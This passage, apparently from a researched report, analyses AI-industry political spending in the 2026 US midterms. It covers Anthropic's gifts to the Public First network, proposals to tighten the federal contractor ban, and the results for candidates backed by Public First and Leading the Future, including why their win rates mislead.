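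The center wants three changes. Stronger disclosure rules would make money easier to trace to its source, which would affect Public First Action's anonymous donors much more than Anthropic, since Anthropic announced its gifts. Stricter coordination rules would ensure that outside spending is really independent of candidates. The third change is an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending, and the center considers the other two inadequate without it. Even that would leave most lobbying and issue advertising legal, so Anthropic could probably still have made a restricted donation much like July's.

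### Bauer's proposal for federal contractors

Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, proposes that Congress strengthen the ban on federal contractors, which he thinks is a more promising route. Bauer (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, accepts that most campaign finance regulation since the 1970s has failed, partly because the Supreme Court has sharply limited what Congress can do. But the courts have left Congress more room to restrict federal contractors, and many AI companies are contractors because they sell technology to the government. Bauer thinks there is a reasonably good chance that the Supreme Court would uphold a carefully written version of the stronger ban.

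The argument rests on the ban's original purpose. In 1940 a leading Senate sponsor said the greatest source of corruption in American politics was money from people who profit from government contracts. Congress wanted officials to do their jobs competently and impartially, without political pressure. To Bauer, AI companies seem to be a special case because they have almost unlimited resources and their technology could transform the economy and politics. Bauer cites a *Forbes* estimate that ten of the AI executives at a recent White House meeting had together given $145 million in connection with the midterms.

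Bauer calls the current contractor ban "astonishingly weak". Other laws already stop corporations from giving directly to candidates and parties, so in Bauer's view the ban mainly affects partnerships, sole proprietors and some limited liability companies. This understates the ban's effect on a company like Anthropic, because it also prohibits giving to super PACs. The ban is the most obvious legal reason for Anthropic to have kept its $40 million out of elections, even if weak enforcement makes it easy for a less cautious company to ignore.

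Anthropic could object that its gifts are already consistent with the principle behind Bauer's reform, and that contractors have always been free to lobby. A stronger ban might or might not stop such gifts, depending on how Congress treated nonprofits. If it barred contractors from funding any nonprofit that also gives to super PACs, the restriction on Anthropic's money would no longer be enough, and the company would have to fund a policy group with no electoral arm.

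Such a ban could also affect the two networks very unequally. Leading the Future's super PACs have relied mostly on a few wealthy people, such as the Brockmans. A ban that covered only companies would cut off Public First Action's largest known donor but leave personal gifts like the Brockmans' untouched. To treat both sides alike, Congress would have to restrict personal donations by contractors' executives, which would probably be much harder to defend in court.

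## July to November 2026: the candidates backed and how they fared

When Anthropic announced its second gift in July, Reuters named three candidates whom the Public First network had supported: Pete Ricketts, the Republican senator from Nebraska; Brian Poindexter, a Democrat running for the House in Ohio; and Kevin Hern, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Oklahoma. All three won on 3 November, but most of the network's election money in 2026 backed candidates who lost.

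### Ricketts, Poindexter and Hern

The network's committees spent the money on independent expenditures, according to the FEC filings that Transformer compiles, although Reuters wrote that they had "donated" to the three candidates.

| Candidate | Independent expenditures | Main opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pete Ricketts | $262,625 by Defending Our Values | Dan Osborn, independent | Won by 49.8 to 44.2 percent |
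| Brian Poindexter | $570,204 by Jobs and Democracy | Max Miller, Republican | Won |
| Kevin Hern | $808,341 by Defending Our Values | N'Kiyla Jasmine Thomas, Democrat | Won by 57.2 to 39.3 percent |

Of the three, only Ricketts has a well-documented appeal to the network. He supports keeping AI chips away from China. For the other two, Reuters says only that the committees support candidates who share their agenda, and FEC filings don't record a committee's reasons for backing a candidate.

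The network spent $262,625 on Ricketts, all of it in the Republican primary, according to Citation Needed. He won that primary in May with 82 percent of the vote against minimal opposition. In November he had a closer race than the other Republican the network backed, beating Osborn, a former union leader, by about 44,000 votes.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto industry spent almost $13.5 million opposing Osborn in the November race, about 51 times what Defending Our Values had spent on Ricketts. Ricketts sits on the Senate Banking Committee, which matters a great deal to crypto companies. If outside money from either the crypto or the AI industry saved him, it was almost certainly crypto money. Ricketts also had donors on the other side of the AI dispute. By Citation Needed's count, Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Microsoft and two other companies,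 or their executives, gave his campaign $86,500. So the network's support probably did more to show Republicans that it could be an ally than to keep Ricketts in the Senate.

Hern was a safer candidate to back. He had chaired the House Republican Policy Committee until March 2026, and was running for the seat Markwayne Mullin had left to become secretary of homeland security. Mullin's appointed replacement could not seek a full term. Hern won by 18 points. The $808,341 is very unlikely to explain that margin, though it may have been more useful earlier, when he still needed the nomination. He took office on 30 November, weeks before most of the other new senators, because the election also filled the rest of the current term.

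Poindexter's race is the one in which the network is most likely to have made a difference, since he took a seat that a Republican had held since 2023. But the national mood helped him a lot. Democrats went from five of Ohio's 15 House seats to eight, and Sherrod Brown, whom the crypto industry had helped to defeat in 2024, won the state's special Senate election on the same day. That makes it hard to attribute Poindexter's win to Jobs and Democracy's $570,204.

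### How much the network spent

After the election, Public First said it had spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates had won. Bloomberg reported these figures on 7 November.

The spending reported to the FEC is much smaller. By 1 December, according to Transformer, Jobs and Democracy had reported $18.49 million in independent expenditures and Defending Our Values $7.88 million, about $26.4 million together. Overheads don't explain the difference, because the two committees had spent only $27.8 million for all purposes by the end of September.

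About $35 million of the $63 million must therefore have come from elsewhere, most likely from the nonprofit, Public First Action, whose policy work doesn't count as independent expenditure. If so, most of the network's spending was on what the law treats as policy work. The $24.3 million that the nonprofit sent to its super PACs by September would be about 41 percent of its total spending, within the tax limit as it is usually read. Anthropic's $40 million would have been enough to cover the rest.

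It would also mean that the nonprofit's policy spending rose after the second gift from about $5 million by July to $35 million by the election. A group buying television time could increase its spending that quickly, but both figures are approximate and neither comes from an audit.

#### Why the totals differ

Two other totals, which cover both sides of the AI dispute, also differ. Stan reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, using the tracker Molly White runs alongside the newsletter *Citation Needed*. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, gives $72.3 million, based on Transformer's tracker. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports $48 million for the safety side alone.

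| Total | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $26.4 million | Transformer | Independent expenditures by the Public First network |
| $48 million | Curi | Safety groups and individual donors, by mid-October |
| More than $63 million | Public First | Apparently the network and its nonprofit |
| $72.3 million | Gage | AI-focused super PACs on both sides, by 6 November |
| $79 million | Stan | AI super PACs on both sides |
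| $250 million | White | AI and crypto super PACs together |

Gage divides the $72.3 million into $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. The $44.4 million is about $18 million more than the Public First network spent, because it includes newer groups such as Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers back. Curi's figure, though earlier, is even higher because it also includes donations from individuals.

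The $6.7 million difference between Gage's total and Stan's probably comes from how they count the industry's spending. Citation Needed's *Networks* already listed Leading the Future at $24.7 million in July. WIRED, which Stan cites, reported that the network then spent about $10 million on the general election. Together these come to nearly $35 million, about $7 million more than Gage's figure for the industry's entire side, which is close to the full difference. The totals also depend on which committees each tracker includes. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a "curated set of PACs with known ties to the AI industry", so it doesn't count committees outside that set, however much they talk about AI.

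Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, credits AI-sceptical groups with $21 million and says that only two candidates had received more than $1 million in support from them. Neither was Alex Bores, so the $21 million evidently excludes the $15 million that the Public First network spent on him.

These totals don't contradict Public First's $63 million figure, because they aren't meant to include a nonprofit's lobbying and issue advertising. But nobody outside the organisation can confirm that figure, and it isn't directly comparable with Leading the Future's FEC figures, which measure something different.

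### Who won and who lost

Gage names eight candidates from the network whose races ended in November with a clear result, besides Ricketts. Adding Ricketts, Hern and Bores gives this record:

| Candidate | Race | Network's independent expenditures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D) | New York 12th, primary | $15.03 million | Lost |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas 35th | $1.49 million | Lost |
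| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd | $959,908 | Lost |
| Alexandra Mealer (R) | Texas 9th | $904,612 | Lost |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | $857,426 | Lost |
| Kevin Hern (R) | Oklahoma, Senate | $808,341 | Won |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado 8th | $599,445, all against his opponent, Gabe Evans | Won |
| Brian Poindexter (D) | Ohio 7th | $570,204 | Won |
| Bob Brooks (D) | Pennsylvania 7th | $263,250 | Won |
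| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska, Senate | $262,625 | Won |
| Scott Wiener (D) | California 11th | None reported | Won |

Gage calls Ricketts the exception among the network's losing Republicans, but Hern won too.

The network spent another $4.6 million on six other politicians, supporting Valerie Foushee, Colin Allred, Celeste Maloy and John Cowan, and opposing Daniel Franzese and Briscoe Cain.

Public First's count of 17 candidates is hard to reconcile with these filings, which show 13 people whom the super PACs directly supported, or 14 with Rutinel. Wiener makes 15, although Jobs and Democracy reported no spending on him. Public First may also be counting politicians whom its nonprofit promoted through issue advertising. Including Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey congressman it praised in February, would add a win, since he was re-elected in a district that forecasters rated solidly Democratic.

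Ten of the 17 candidates won, a success rate of 59 percent. The record is far worse when measured by money. The five losers in the table account for $19.2 million of the $26.4 million, so at least 73 percent of the money backed losing candidates. Most of that $19.2 million went to Bores's race. Without it, the losing share is at least 37 percent, which is respectable for a group that worked with both parties in a year when one of them collapsed.

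The spending on the losing Republicans may also have partly achieved its purpose. By July, Defending Our Values had spent about $4.7 million supporting Republicans, roughly two-thirds of its total for them over the whole cycle. Much of that money was probably going towards winning nominations, and De La Cruz, Marques, Mealer and Singer all won theirs. A network that wants Republicans to believe that supporting AI rules is safe could count those nominations as progress, although it would have preferred the candidates to reach Congress.

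### Leading the Future and South Carolina

Leading the Future supported many more candidates, more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans by Curi's count. Most were in safe seats. Gage lists three competitive general-election races it entered, and it lost all three. In Montana's 1st district, its Republican committee spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint. In North Carolina's 1st, it backed Laurie Buckhout. The largest loss by far was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate.

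Graham had taken over the seat in July after the death of her brother, Lindsey Graham. At a debate in August she said, "We need to build data centers". Rouhandeh reports that this was unusual in a year when many Republicans were backing away from the subject. Her Democratic opponent, the doctor Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and put up a website with that name.

Graham's opponents then used the industry's support against her. A group helping Democrats ran an advertisement claiming that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign" so that they would face no regulation. A New York Times/Siena poll published on 28 October had the candidates tied at 48 percent in a state that Republicans normally win easily. Andrews won the election. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects victory speeches from that night, including hers, in which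 she said that local people should make decisions about their communities, "not the billionaires or data center companies".

(Estimates of the spending vary here too. Rouhandeh had $4.5 million before the vote, while Gage found only $3.2 million in Transformer's FEC data. The lower figure may miss one of the two committees.)

The loss fits the pattern from Manhattan, where Bores's supporters cited the attacks on him as a reason to vote for him. When voters associate a candidate with an unpopular industry, $4.8 million of advertising may help the candidate less than it helps an opponent who can point to it. South Carolina doesn't prove this, since Republicans also lost in many places where no AI money was spent. But the candidate was a particularly poor choice for testing whether Leading the Future's money was still an asset.

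Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That fairly describes Leading the Future's results in competitive races, but Public First's own committees reported no spending in any of the three races that Leading the Future lost. The two networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, where the industry's choice, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat Scott Singer despite the $857,426 that Defending Our Values had spent on Singer.

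Leading the Future seems to have been cautious well before the results came in. Sledge found that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, while its network held $34 million in cash. Sledge also found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks the FEC's disclosure rules.

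### Why win rates mislead

Both networks backed a decent number of winners, but that shows little. White best explains why, and the clearest example comes from crypto.

A spokesman for Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White split the races by how close forecasters expected them to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. These figures add up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly short of Fairshake's own total. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went toward candidates who lost.

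White's *Election results* uses published ratings to separate competitive races, rated "toss-up" or "lean," from uncompetitive ones, rated "likely" or "solid." A committee can raise its win rate by giving small sums to favorites in uncompetitive races. For example, a committee that spends $100,000 on each of nine safe races it wins and $5 million on one close race it loses has won 90 percent of its races with 15 percent of its money.

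White argues that these small gifts reward loyalty to the industry as well as improving the statistics. They may be a sensible use of money, because a member of Congress with a safe seat can write laws for decades and may remember who helped. But a win in a safe seat isn't evidence that the gift changed the result.

Most of Leading the Future's candidates won, but the winners probably received less than half of its general-election spending. WIRED reported that this spending, about $10 million, went mostly to safe seats. But if the $4.8 million figure for South Carolina is right, that race and Montana's took more than half of the money.

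Public First's count of 10 out of 17 has the opposite flaw. In that count, Ricketts, who received $262,625 in a primary he was certain to win, cancels out Bores, who received 57 times as much in a close race. The count also includes Hern, who ran in a state that Republicans won by 18 points even in a terrible year for the party. The figure would be more informative if Public First published the 17 names, the amount it spent on each, and the forecasters' rating of each race when it began spending.

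### The Democratic wave

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By the morning after the election, the Associated Press had counted at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that had changed hands (cited in Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The House figure later passed 40. Democrats also won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

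In an election like that, a group's win rate mainly reveals which party it backed. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, which compares FEC filings up to 13 November with the results, shows how extreme the split was among the biggest spenders on the general election:

| Group | Side | General-election money in called races | Share that backed winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLF PAC | Republican, Senate | $345.1 million | 3 percent |
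| WinSenate | Democratic, Senate | $281.5 million | 100 percent |
| HMP | Democratic, House | $275.8 million | 91 percent |
| CLF | Republican, House | $221.5 million | 4 percent |

This does not show that the Republican groups' advertisements were 30 times worse. The Public First network's results also split largely by party. All four Democrats in the table of its candidates who reached November won, and four of the six Republicans lost. The other two Republicans were running for the Senate in Nebraska and Oklahoma. A forecaster who knew only each candidate's party and state would have done about as well as one who knew whom the network supported.

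The wave also hurt Leading the Future, since all three of its candidates who lost competitive races were Republicans. The two networks clearly opposed each other in only one race, in Florida, where the Democrat won with the backing of one of them.

The perfect records of some newer groups call for the same caution. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which try to make support from the AI industry a liability for candidates, opposed ten candidates between them in the general election, and all ten lost. Gage counts 11 losses because both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican who lost to Brown in Ohio, and warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. Nine of the ten were Republicans. The tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, is the most interesting case because a Democratic wave can't explain his loss.

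### Data centres and the exit polls

Voters' anger about data centres was easier to see. On the same day, they voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Edgewater, Florida, added a data centre ban to its city charter, while voters in Perry, Ohio, approved limits on large data centre operators that want tax breaks. According to the same report, Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races for federal office or governor.

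These votes are much better evidence of voters' opinions than any candidate's victory, since a ballot measure covers a single issue, but here that issue is data centres. Someone who votes against a local data centre may be worried about electricity bills or noise, and may have no view on whether an independent evaluator should test a frontier model. The network has other priorities, so it can't easily claim these votes as support for its programme.

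An NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The issue ranked only 29th of 39 in the survey taken around the New York primary, but the two results are compatible because a voter can call many things a major factor and still rank most of them above AI. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, notes that more people cited other concerns, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, and the answers don't show which way anyone's concern influenced their vote.

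Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that this was not "the AI election" and that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. That seems right for the candidates whom the Public First network backed. The wave is enough to explain nearly all of their results, and none of the results needs AI to explain it. South Carolina is the most likely exception, because data centres were central to Andrews's campaign and the polls were tied a week before the vote. Even there, Andrews told Newsweek that voters also wanted lower costs, an end to the war and better healthcare.

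The wave may still matter more for AI policy than anything the networks did. Hashim expected strong AI legislation to become much more likely under a Democratic Congress. He thought the party might end up with 56 Senate seats, but Leading the Future has pointed out that AI regulation will need 60 votes there, so a bill would then need at least four Republicans. That makes the Public First network's spending on Republicans useful in a way its win rate doesn't show, because Ricketts and Hern will both be voting in the Senate. Neither is committed to any particular bill, but both have some reason to listen to the network, which matters more when a bill needs Republican votes than it would if Democrats held 60 seats.

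### After the election

Both networks said they would carry on. Brad Carson of the Public First network told Politico, "We showed our might." Leading the Future said it was committed to a "multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show "who actually cares".

Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to WIRED. It may find new money harder to raise. Curi reported in October that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

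The Public First network's super PACs had far less money. On 30 September, Jobs and Democracy held $670,390, Defending Our Values $632,871 and Public First $478,562, or about $1.8 million in all. The FEC required them to file post-election reports by 3 December.

The nonprofit may have much more. Public First Action said in June that it had raised over $80 million, and Anthropic's second $20 million would bring the total past $100 million. Subtracting the $63 million that Public First says it spent leaves about $37 million, nearly twice Leading the Future's balance. The balance could be about $20 million lower if the June total already included a pledge from Anthropic. Donors may also have barred some of the remaining money from going to candidates. If so, the network would begin the next cycle as it began this one, with plenty of money for policy work but needing other donors to pay for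 elections.

Anthropic is also building its own political operation. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election* that the company was hiring someone to lead a team that will work with presidential candidates from both parties. According to the job advertisement, the team will offer candidates and their advisers AI policy education "on equal terms". It will also prepare Anthropic's executives to talk with candidates, plan for the party conventions and the transition to a new administration, and run the company's political funding programme.

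Companies usually handle such contacts through their government affairs staff. Bruce Freed, who runs the nonpartisan Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that he had not seen a company set up anything so formal, and interpreted it as an attempt to shape or stave off regulation. Anthropic is clearly trying to shape regulation, since it says it wants candidates to understand "the case for governing it well". It seems less likely to be trying to stave off regulation, because it has been asking for binding rules, though some of its critics think it wants those rules as a way of avoiding stricter ones.

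Gage still put Anthropic's total donations to Public First Action at $40 million on 6 November, so the company had not publicly added a third donation by the time voting ended.
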